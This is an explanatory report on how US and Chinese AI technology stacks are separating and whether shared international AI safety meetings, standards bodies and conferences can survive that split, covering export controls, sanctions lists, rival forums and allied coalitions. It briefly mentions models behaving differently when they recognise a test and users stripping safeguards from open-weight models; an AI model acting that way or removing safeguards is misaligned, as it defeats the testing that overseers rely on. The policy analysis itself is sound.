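# Separate National Technology Stacks and the Future of Shared International Meetings on AI

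## Technology stacks, decoupling and AI meetings explained

A technology stack is the set of layers that a digital service depends on, from cables and chips through cloud computing and AI models to phone apps. The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and each has been moving its stack to domestic or friendly suppliers while shutting the other out of parts of it. Officials, companies and researchers from the two countries still meet at summits, United Nations sessions, standards committees and scientific conferences. Some of those meetings deal with technical AI safety, which covers how to test, secure, monitor and control AI systems. Observers disagree about whether such meetings can stay shared as the two countries' stacks separate, and their arguments draw on engineering, trade law and diplomacy.

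### The layers beneath a chatbot

There is no agreed number of layers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) lists three: infrastructure, models and applications. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (August 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, lists eight, beginning with raw materials and energy. Rhodium Group argues that the usual short list of chips, cloud and models overstates the United States' position because it leaves out layers where China is strong. This section uses five layers, which are enough to follow a question typed into a chatbot. The example is the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and it is compared with American products.

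The application is the part of the technology stack that users see, and any government can restrict it on its own territory. South Korea suspended downloads of the DeepSeek app in February 2025, although people who already had it could keep using it, DW reported. Australia banned it from government devices that month, and the Czech Republic barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's services in July, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). One reason for such restrictions is that DeepSeek, according to its privacy policy, stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China. American companies also withhold their applications. ChatGPT is unavailable in China, RTÉ noted, though some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Anthropic, which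 develops the Claude models, complained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It closed its services to any business more than half owned by companies from an unsupported region, wherever that business operates.

The model, the trained system that produces the answers, sits beneath the application. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. Nobody can then take those copies back, including DeepSeek and the Chinese and US governments. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an interface that the developer can switch off, or be forced to switch off by its government. In June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 for all users, days after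 launch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the Commerce Department then lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. Closed models may also support Chinese ones less visibly. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

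The model runs in a data centre, which usually belongs to a cloud company. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market and that customers find it hard and expensive to switch. Chinese cloud companies have won very little AI business abroad, so China has few foreign customers to cut off at this layer. The United States has many, including Chinese companies that rent computing in third countries. In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule to stop such rentals from getting round its limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, since 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent,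 in China.

The United States has its strongest leverage over chips, but it shares that leverage with allies. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips in California, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Two American firms and one German firm hold 85 per cent of the market for chip design software. The success of a US attempt to cut China off therefore depends on how far Dutch, Taiwanese, German, Japanese and Korean companies cooperate. China's leverage is one step further down the supply chain, in materials. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials, by Rhodium Group's count, and it has a measure that in principle bars exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony products with both civilian and military uses. Beijing has suspended that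 measure until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The question and the answer travel over a network of radio masts, fibre and undersea cables. China can use the Great Firewall, its national system for filtering foreign sites, to stop traffic at its border. Neither China nor the United States can switch off the other's domestic network, but each keeps the other's equipment makers out of its own, and the two compete for customers in the rest of the world. The layers also depend on each other in unexpected ways. For example, a restriction on germanium can slow down a cloud company in Virginia, because AI data centres use enormous quantities of optical fibre, which has germanium in its glass core. China produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium.

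### Competition, decoupling and splintering

Commentators often treat three different things as one, and the simplest of them is competition. Rhodium Group cites figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and American models for 31 per cent. One country's developers gained on the other's without anything ceasing to work. Developers chose between both countries' models on one platform, and many companies run models from several suppliers side by side.

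Decoupling is a policy of deliberately reducing one country's technological dependence on another, and it can be partial. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, written around 2024 at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes Beijing as planning for self-reliance in computing power and models while keeping useful links with foreign researchers. Chinese developers at that time still relied on American software frameworks such as PyTorch, and the government was paying for domestic substitutes in case Washington restricted the American ones.

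Splintering is an outcome in which parts of a shared network or technology work less well together, or not at all. Splintering and decoupling can each happen without the other. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009 but kept buying American chips for years, which was splintering with very little decoupling. A Chinese data centre that replaces a Korean storage drive with one from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC has decoupled a little, but the new drive still works with everyone else's equipment.

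In *The Great Divide*, written for the consultancy BCG, Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States and China are each building a stack to reduce their dependence on the other, and that the stacks are becoming incompatible as a result. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester give a reason to doubt this in a 2025 guest post for the Internet Governance Project. They argue that operating systems and network protocols are useful only if nearly everyone adopts the same ones, but that language models work at the application layer and have no such need. AI may therefore never have an equivalent of the Windows and Intel standard that once dominated personal computers. The degree of incompatibility probably differs by layer. Software written for Nvidia's chips needs reworking before it runs on Huawei's, but a business can replace the American model behind a chat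 window with a Chinese one with modest effort.

The Manchester authors also divide decoupling into less collaboration, less dependence and diverging technical paths. Meetings fall under collaboration, where they report that joint workshops, conferences and professional exchanges have become fewer and more restricted. They give no count, so their claim is a reason to look for evidence but cannot replace it.

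The split has spread from one layer of technology to the next over more than 25 years. China began building its network filters in the late 1990s. Platforms were next, with China blocking the main American social networks in 2009 and India banning TikTok in 2020. The United States issued its rules on advanced chips in October 2022 and October 2023, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. AI models followed, with government bans on DeepSeek from early 2025, Anthropic's ownership rule in September 2025 and the controls on Fable 5 in June 2026. In July 2026, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new intergovernmental body, was founded in Shanghai.

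### Kinds of meeting and what they can produce

From here on, "shared forum" means a meeting or body that includes both the United States and China, or researchers from both countries. These forums differ considerably in what they can achieve.

| Kind of meeting | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | States that negotiate or have joined a treaty | Rules that bind the states that ratify them |
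| Summit | Leaders and ministers, often with company executives | Declarations and voluntary pledges |
| UN process | Diplomats from all member states, sometimes with expert panels | Resolutions, reports and recommendations, seldom binding |
| Standards body | Engineers from companies, universities and national delegations | Shared definitions and test methods, voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
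| Research conference | Scientists, in a personal or institutional capacity | Published results, common methods, personal contact |
| Track 1 talks | Government officials | Commitments between governments, and channels for use in a crisis |
| Track 1.5 talks | Officials together with outside experts | Ideas that officials can try out without committing their governments |
| Track 2 talks | Outside experts only | Joint statements without official force, and personal contact |

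Few meetings include both officials with the authority to make commitments and experts with deep technical knowledge. A minister can sign a declaration but will not spend an afternoon on whether a test for dangerous cyber skills gives the same result in two laboratories. The engineers who could settle that question cannot commit a government to anything. If one kind of forum is lost, another therefore cannot simply take over its work. For example, a bilateral summit is a poor replacement for a standards committee, and a research conference cannot write a treaty.

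Binding agreements also attract fewer countries. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds only the states that ratify it, and China took no part in drafting it. The declaration from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, is not legally binding, and both the United States and China endorsed it.

A forum can stop being shared in several ways. The host may not invite a country. A government may stay away, or attend and refuse to sign. Researchers may drop out of a scientific meeting because of visa problems, a cautious employer or legal limits on whom the organisers can serve, even if no government has decided to end the exchange.

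### Export controls and the two US lists

An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces the American system to several statutes, which cover weapons and dual-use items that have both civilian and military applications. Most commercial exports do not need a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it.

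The Entity List restricts exports based on who receives them. BIS uses it to name foreign companies, universities, government bodies and individuals that it reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a licence to send controlled items to anyone on the list, and officials most often presume they will refuse it. The list began in 1997 as a warning about weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds for listing have since widened.

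The Entity List restricts exports, re-exports and transfers of items under US jurisdiction. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) says that US companies may deal with listed entities, but with caution. The list does not by itself forbid a bank transfer, and an employee of a listed company who visits the United States may buy ordinary goods there. But giving that visitor controlled source code or technical knowledge may count as a "deemed export", as if the knowledge had left the country, and require a licence. The legal risk at a meeting therefore depends much more on what people disclose than on who attends.

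The Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list is far more severe than the Entity List. *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, says it covers people and companies that act for targeted countries, along with others such as terrorists and narcotics traffickers. The Treasury blocks their assets, and US persons generally may not deal with them. The ban also applies to any entity in which a listed party holds half or more, directly or indirectly, according to a note by the law firm Willkie. The Entity List's requirements do not currently apply automatically to a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to extend them to certain affiliates but then suspended it, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until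 10 January 2027.

Conference organisers who confuse the two lists can exclude far more people than the law requires, a problem central to a dispute over sanctions at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

China has similar instruments. In April 2025 it put 11 US entities on an "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trading with China and making new investments there (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). That month it also banned dual-use exports to 16 US entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). Beijing has suspended both measures for two months from 10 November 2026, under an understanding reached in trade talks with Washington. The Chinese suspensions and the American one on affiliates expire within weeks of each other in January 2027, so anyone planning a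 joint meeting for next spring cannot yet know which rules will apply.

### Four views of what happens to shared meetings

One view is that international AI meetings will divide as the technology has. On this view, people who build on different models and chips, under different laws, will have less to discuss and will hold more information they want to keep secret, and each side will end up with its own institutions.

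Another view is that the United States and its allies should meet without their rivals because they would get more done. Rhodium Group argues for such a coalition on industrial grounds. It says China is the only country with a credible path to high self-sufficiency across the whole stack, while American strengths depend on partners, so the partners need to coordinate.

Supporters of one forum for all states reply that AI also affects countries that don't build it, and that rules written by one bloc will have little influence in the other. China makes these arguments for WAICO.

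The last, more modest view is that rivals can compete over nearly everything and still talk about a narrow set of safety topics, because some accidents would hurt both sides. A person can hold this view and also favour allied meetings. Rhodium Group, for example, is interested in a coalition but also thinks shared fear of AI-driven cyberattacks opens the prospect of a credible US–China safety dialogue.

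These positions differ partly on facts, namely how far each layer has split, whether governments still attend and sign the same agreements, how much of scientific life sanctions law reaches, and whether direct talks between Washington and Beijing could replace wider meetings. Other differences are matters of judgement. Allies meeting on their own can agree on safeguards for closed American models, but they have no influence over a Chinese open-weight model that their own companies have already downloaded. Including China might give a meeting some influence over such models, but sharing a method for finding a model's dangerous abilities could also teach a rival how to build them.

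## The view that separate technology leads to separate forums

It is mainly scholars of law and world politics who argue that AI meetings will divide as the technology has. The law professor Aziz Huq made the case in "A World Divided Over Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs written a few months after China, the United States and the European Union had all signed the Bletchley declaration. He thought the signatures were misleading, because governments were already fighting over chips, technical standards and data. He expected those fights to produce a legal order of "fracture and distance, not entanglement", and he warned that it might make some global projects impossible, including an intergovernmental panel on AI.

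The warning about the panel now looks wrong. In July 2026 a UN scientific panel on AI presented its first report to a meeting of all 193 member states, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). However, this panel was easier to set up than a panel of governments because its 40 members are individual experts.

Huq's wider claim has more support. After the United States and China both published AI plans in July 2025, the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub (2025) at George Washington University warned of "competing realms of AI products and governance". The Council on Foreign Relations essay *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* describes 2025 as the year when hopes of global coherence gave way to fragmented regulation. None of this explains why different chips should lead to different meetings, but four mechanisms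 could.

### Control of shared networks

Large networks tend to grow hubs, a few points through which most of the traffic passes. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that a government with legal authority over a hub, and the agencies and laws to exercise it, can use the hub against other states in two ways. It can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the US government could collect enormous amounts of data from American companies but had no legal means of making them cut other countries off.

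States that fear being coerced through a network may leave it or build a substitute once the harms of staying outweigh the benefits. Farrell and Newman give the example of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. When the United States moved to cut ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government appears to have rethought its whole dependence on foreign chipmakers. Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, calls it a paradox that each act of coercion gives the target a reason to become less vulnerable, which weakens the next act. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, reportedly works closely with chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon.

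Farrell and Newman studied money and data, but one of their observations also applies to conferences: "Focal points of cooperation have become sites of control." International meetings have hubs too. The host country issues the visas, one country's law binds the organising body, and a company's servers hold the papers and code. If a government uses any of these to exclude or monitor participants from a rival country, that country has a reason to found its own conference and later its own archive. If this view is right, new Chinese venues should appear soon after exclusions, and Chinese participation should fall fastest in bodies that US law can reach.

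The mechanism fails where there is no hub for a state to control. Farrell and Newman give the example of the oil market, which has no single point of control, and a summit that moves from country to country is similar. The mechanism also fails if the state that controls the hub gives up that control. Until 2016 the US government supervised ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. After Edward Snowden exposed the extent of American surveillance, the US government accepted that ICANN had to be independent, and both countries still take part in it.

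### Rival institutions

States can also divide a forum because they dislike its rules. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes what happens when a group of states wants to change an international body but cannot do so from inside. If the group has somewhere else to go, and others believe it will go there, the body normally adapts. If others doubt the threat, or someone with a veto blocks the change, the group may take the issue to an existing body with friendlier rules ("regime shifting") or found a new one ("competitive regime creation"). The paper counts either move as contested multilateralism only if the second body's rules conflict with the original body's rules or significantly modify them.

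One case concerns patents. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stricter protection, but developing countries wanted looser rules, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gave every country one vote. The rich countries took the issue to the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, where they could offer lower tariffs on the condition that other countries accepted their text. They got their treaty in 1994. The rich countries remained members of WIPO throughout, and although it lost much of its influence, it recovered some when later trade talks stalled.

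Something like this is more likely for AI than a walkout. Both powers would still send junior delegations to shared meetings, but take the business they cared about to bodies whose members and rules they preferred. Some of the evidence fits. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part in the UN meeting in July only at working level. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* describes China as preferring UN processes in which governments decide, rather than those, like the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil society also have a say. China also now has WAICO, with 29 founding signatories.

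A second organisation would divide states if membership were exclusive, but not if they could join both. According to Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), Washington has reportedly warned countries that signed its statement on AI opportunity that they cannot belong to both camps. Singapore received assurances in May that it would not have to choose, then a letter in August telling it to choose. Schoemaker (2026) objects in *The Politics of Inevitability* that presenting such a choice as inevitable leaves states with limited capacity less room to shape their own future.

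Technology could lead to separate forums partly through customers, since a government that runs its public services on Chinese equipment would have a practical reason to join a Chinese-led body. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, describes the United States building a bloc through control of chips and supply chains, and China building one through access, training, infrastructure and institutions. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, agrees that China's technology exports and diplomacy support each other, but points out that developing countries use Chinese AI products selectively without endorsing Beijing's ideas about governance. Basu also expected WAICO to complement the UN by giving China a place to build agreement before taking it there. If so, WAICO would not yet meet Morse and Keohane's definition, because its rules would not conflict with the UN's.

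Morse and Keohane describe a pattern but do not claim to explain it. Separate technology could make states dissatisfied with a forum, but so could an election. At the start of 2026, the Trump administration left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber defences. Neither departure had much to do with which country's chips were in use. To show that the split in technology causes states to leave forums, one would need to find them leaving forums on the layers that have split while staying in forums on the layers that have not.

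### Fewer things in common to test

Engineers sit on standards committees because their products have to work together. Huq compares technical standards to railway gauges, arguing that nobody could have built a national railway if every American state had required its own gauge. He gives the example of data centres, for which China set energy-efficiency standards incompatible with Western ones after US sanctions on Huawei in August 2019. The EU's AI Act relies on three European standards bodies rather than the international ones, so the division is not only between the US and China. Zhang thinks companies may eventually have to comply with two sets of technical standards and governance rules. Experts at a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the US and China might split over standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

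A joint safety test needs a model that both sides can run, a measure they agree on and a laboratory whose results they both accept. Any of these could be lost if the two countries' technology separates. In April 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission tightened its restrictions on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong. Those laboratories test devices, not AI models, but a similar rule for model evaluations would leave the two sides with results that neither could use.

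The argument is strongest for hardware and weakest for models. Caixin Global argues that AI will split unevenly, because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, while open-weight models keep circulating. An American laboratory can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it on Nvidia chips. The hardware has little effect on whether the model will help someone plan a cyberattack. Chinese researchers have a harder time testing closed American models, so the models that both sides can test are mostly Chinese.

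The two sides also still share a vocabulary. Participants in the July discussion noted that Chinese AI law uses the same categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk as the international safety reports. The same month, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. The invitation would be good evidence against this mechanism only if American laboratories accepted it.

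Turbov's Cambridge project, described in *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. It expected to find fragmentation, but found that the bodies were converging on similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and security cooperation. They had arrived at these priorities separately because they faced similar problems, not by negotiating a common position. Bodies such as NATO and the African Union can therefore share priorities without meeting. Although the finding looks like a broader rebuttal, it is compatible with divided forums. It does suggest that division would do less harm than Huq fears.

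### Rules that spread from goods to people

Lawmakers usually write export controls with a physical product in mind. As the controls extend to the product's software, and then to what people know about using it, they come closer to covering the ordinary work of a scientific meeting, where participants share new knowledge with foreigners.

Beijing prepared for losing American software frameworks in response to this risk. MERICS reported that, around 2024, members of Congress were pressing to keep Chinese organisations out of projects on RISC-V, an open chip design that engineers in many countries develop together. MERICS thought controls on open-source AI software were unlikely, and open-weight models still move freely. Washington has since applied export controls to a closed model, Fable 5, and to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, neither of which is physically shipped.

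China has moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent company that had already moved its headquarters and core team from China to Singapore. Officials reportedly concluded that some of the company's capabilities were "key technology" that needed approval before any transfer abroad. Zhang reads the decision as a warning that Beijing will not easily let companies or engineers move offshore. Chinese researchers invited to speak overseas might also take it as a warning.

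Huq expected governments to make companies disclose how their algorithms work and to forbid them from sharing that information with other governments. An engineer at a safety meeting could then know exactly why a safeguard had failed but be unable to discuss it with other governments' representatives.

Overcautious employers and organisers would probably do more damage than the rules themselves, but their caution is the easiest of the mechanisms to reverse, and reversing it takes far less time than rebuilding a supply chain. Governments can write clear exemptions for published research and open meetings, and people will come if lawyers trust those exemptions.

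### The Pugwash precedent

The main objection to this view is that the United States and the Soviet Union shared far less technology than the United States and China do now, and their scientists met anyway. In July 1957, 22 scientists, including Americans, Soviets and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Western governments were then restricting sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares CoCom's record with today's controls on China. The Pugwash conferences continued through the Cuban missile crisis and the rest of the Cold War.

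They also dealt with technical questions. By 1962 talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled over how to detect underground explosions, because Moscow regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London that September, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", to reduce the need for inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a December letter to President Kennedy, offering to accept three stations on Soviet soil. The governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

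Pugwash is a problem for the argument about common objects. The two sides' weapons programmes had no suppliers or standards in common, but both sides' seismographs recorded earthquakes in the same way. Those who expect forums to divide also tend to overlook the possibility that full separation would make meetings safer. Farrell and Newman note that states less integrated into the world economy are less exposed to surveillance and chokepoints. Each side might therefore have less to fear from a meeting if the stacks were fully separate, and the present, when they are only half separated, could be the worst time to hold one. But Pugwash does not show that forums stay whole. The Cold War blocs had their own military alliances and economic organisations, and only limited contact about shared dangers survived between them.

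Defenders of the view reply that AI is a different kind of subject, partly because it is commercial. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that compete with one another and guard their methods, whereas the Pugwash physicists were not selling nuclear weapons. Experts at the July discussion complained that outsiders can see little of how these companies manage risk internally, and this would be true even if the United States and China were on excellent terms.

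AI also moves faster. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's report, the panel estimates that the length of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. Pugwash took just over five years to get from its first meeting to the black boxes. At the panel's rate, task length would double about nine to fifteen times in that period. A yearly conference with a slow path to governments would be discussing obsolete systems.

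The last difference is verification. Other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion from the shaking it causes, but distillation leaves almost no trace, and a developer can train a model without anyone abroad noticing. This is a serious obstacle to agreements that limit what each side may build. It matters much less for an exchange about testing, because a laboratory that receives a method for detecting dangerous behaviour can check whether it works on its own models.

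Interdependence may also help keep shared meetings going. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) contrasts the relatively insulated blocs of the Cold War with today's states, which are closely tied by trade, technology and finance, and describes a rivalry that still includes coexistence and mutual dependence. Smaller countries that buy from both sides have good reason to keep both in the same meetings, although the paper finds that staying non-aligned is becoming harder. Some people who accept that the stacks are separating still don't expect the conversation to end. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a technology stack splintering into blocs that no longer share standards, but also argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic risks.

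## The view that trusted partners should meet without rivals

Some governments and companies would prefer a meeting without China even if national technology stacks had never split, because they expect allies to agree faster and share more information. But several of their reasons are much better arguments for joint action on chips or trade than for a separate meeting about safety.

### Reasons to leave China out

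One argument is that a longer American lead would leave more time for safety. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes it in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview with the Council's president, Michael Froman. McGuire thinks that as long as China stays close behind, American politicians will find it extremely hard to impose safety rules that let China narrow the gap, and that it might be unwise to try. He also thinks Chinese developers will neglect safety if they believe they can catch up, so he would cut them off from American computing power. Otherwise, he warns, a future president might have to choose between stopping American AI systems from hacking into companies and keeping the country's technological lead.

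The argument has two weak steps. A government with a long lead may use it to build more powerful systems instead of improving safety, and a developer that has fallen far behind may take more risks to catch up. The argument is also mainly about chips, and the United States could deny China chips and still discuss testing with Chinese engineers. In May 2026 the two governments said they would work together on AI guardrails, although few details had emerged a month later, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026).

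Secrecy is a better reason for keeping a meeting small. An evaluator who has shown that a model can break into a well-defended network has a record of the prompts, tools and software flaws involved, which an attacker could use. Close allies already have rules for exchanging secrets, and some of them also belong to a network of government AI safety institutes. American and British officials jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. They concluded that it was probably about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, McGuire said. The two governments would have been very unlikely to invite Chinese officials to take part. However, much of what evaluators discuss is less sensitive. For example, a method for telling whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test would give an attacker little help. Secrecy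 therefore justifies closing some sessions but is a weak reason for closing a whole conference.

Supporters of coalitions also complain that universal bodies are slow and that a determined state can steer them. There is some evidence of steering. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that Chinese companies had helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries adopted. Beijing also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, but all the major car-making powers backed those rules, so its role does not show that it controlled the body. Steering is also easier when others stay away. The heads of the leading American AI laboratories did not attend the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, while a very large Chinese delegation spent four days there promoting free Chinese models.

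### Who wants a coalition

The US government objects to international governance of AI in general. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to take central control of AI. He went further at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local and that bureaucracy would slow the adoption of AI. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance of maintaining an atmosphere of fear, and said that policies focused on "speculative risks" protect established companies and isolate developing countries.

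Most of these objections would apply equally to a safety body made up of allies. They better support deals between governments on buying and building AI, which Kratsios went on to offer. American practice is also less absolute than the speech. According to the think tank Brookings, both the United States and China signed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different purpose when he proposed a coalition of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted democracies to secure their supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported their strategy. He hoped the coalition's adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain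 than competing. Amodei's main concern in that part of the essay was that autocracies might dominate the technology, so a country's form of government mattered a great deal. The US government has been less strict about this, and its partners include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies.

In June 2026, around the G7 summit in Evian, France, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition that would set international rules for AI. The Next Web reported that Canada agreed. Unlike the American government, the companies asked for rules, but they also had a commercial interest. Days earlier, a US order had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, and a coalition whose members could use them would have restored part of that market. The proposal may still be a good one, but the companies' interest in access is a reason to ask which rules they would accept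 for themselves.

### What Washington has built

The largest result so far is Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration at the launch, and 25 countries had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages joint work on areas from minerals and energy to chips, networks and frontier models. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and protect sensitive technologies from undue access, and they say they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

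On safety, the signatories say only that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security and prosperity. They do not commit to testing models, reporting accidents or restricting dangerous capabilities. At Pax Silica's second summit in June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of the coalition, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). He also said governments should approach AI primarily through opportunity rather than restriction.

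Thirty-five countries endorsed a second text at that summit, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. In it, they support a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and say they will explore exporting their AI technology together. The statement mentions testing once, among the things that companies and citizens should be able to do with AI.

In November ten countries went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The countries could use that group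 to compare tests of frontier models, but so far the State Department has described the groups' work as coordinating policy, strengthening technology partnerships and protecting supply chains.

The San Francisco text could also affect meetings outside the coalition, because its definition of sensitive technologies includes knowledge as well as goods and software. If members wrote a broad version of that definition into their laws, a researcher in London or Singapore might need legal advice before explaining a model's weaknesses to a Chinese colleague. A narrow version, limited to chip-manufacturing secrets, would have little effect on safety research.

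Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies propose packages of American AI technology for foreign buyers, and the government supports the groups it selects with finance and diplomacy. The Commerce Department opened the first call for proposals on 1 April 2026, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The institute, which favours the programme, says diplomatic support may include discouraging "burdensome" foreign regulation. If a buyer wanted strict safety testing, American diplomats might therefore argue against it.

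In New Delhi, Kratsios added several initiatives to support the exports. One would fit partner countries' own AI companies into the American stack, and another would send Peace Corps volunteers to help put AI into public services. The most relevant to safety is an AI Agent Standards Initiative, meant to produce secure, industry-led standards for AI agents. If exported American systems followed those standards, they could become common in many countries without agreement at any international meeting.

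The G7 discussion responded to the order on Anthropic's models. At a dinner on 15 June, officials from several member countries suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It would have let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The leaders then discussed exempting a limited number of partners from the ban, three diplomatic sources told Reuters (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The National (2026) reported that the European governments were expected to lobby to be among them.

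In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, said he expected progress on wider access within weeks, the G7 Research Group noted. Washington lifted its controls at the end of June, which removed the most urgent reason for the scheme.

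Allied governments have had several opportunities to discuss safety without China, but have used most of them to discuss supply chains and market access. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows two close allies can do technical work together. But there is little sign so far that excluding China makes a larger group more interested in that work.

Pax Silica has also been slow to produce results in its own field. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean calls it the best-placed initiative of its kind but finds few tangible outcomes. He reports criticism that it is non-binding and unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico. His examples of progress include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up customs checks in Panama.

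### What a coalition cannot reach

An agreement among allies would not bind the developers of Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, and McGuire points out that users can strip the safeguards from these models fairly easily. He estimates that Chinese developers are about six to eight months behind American ones. If allies agreed to withhold a dangerous capability, and a Chinese company then developed it and released the weights, the agreement would have delayed its release by roughly that long.

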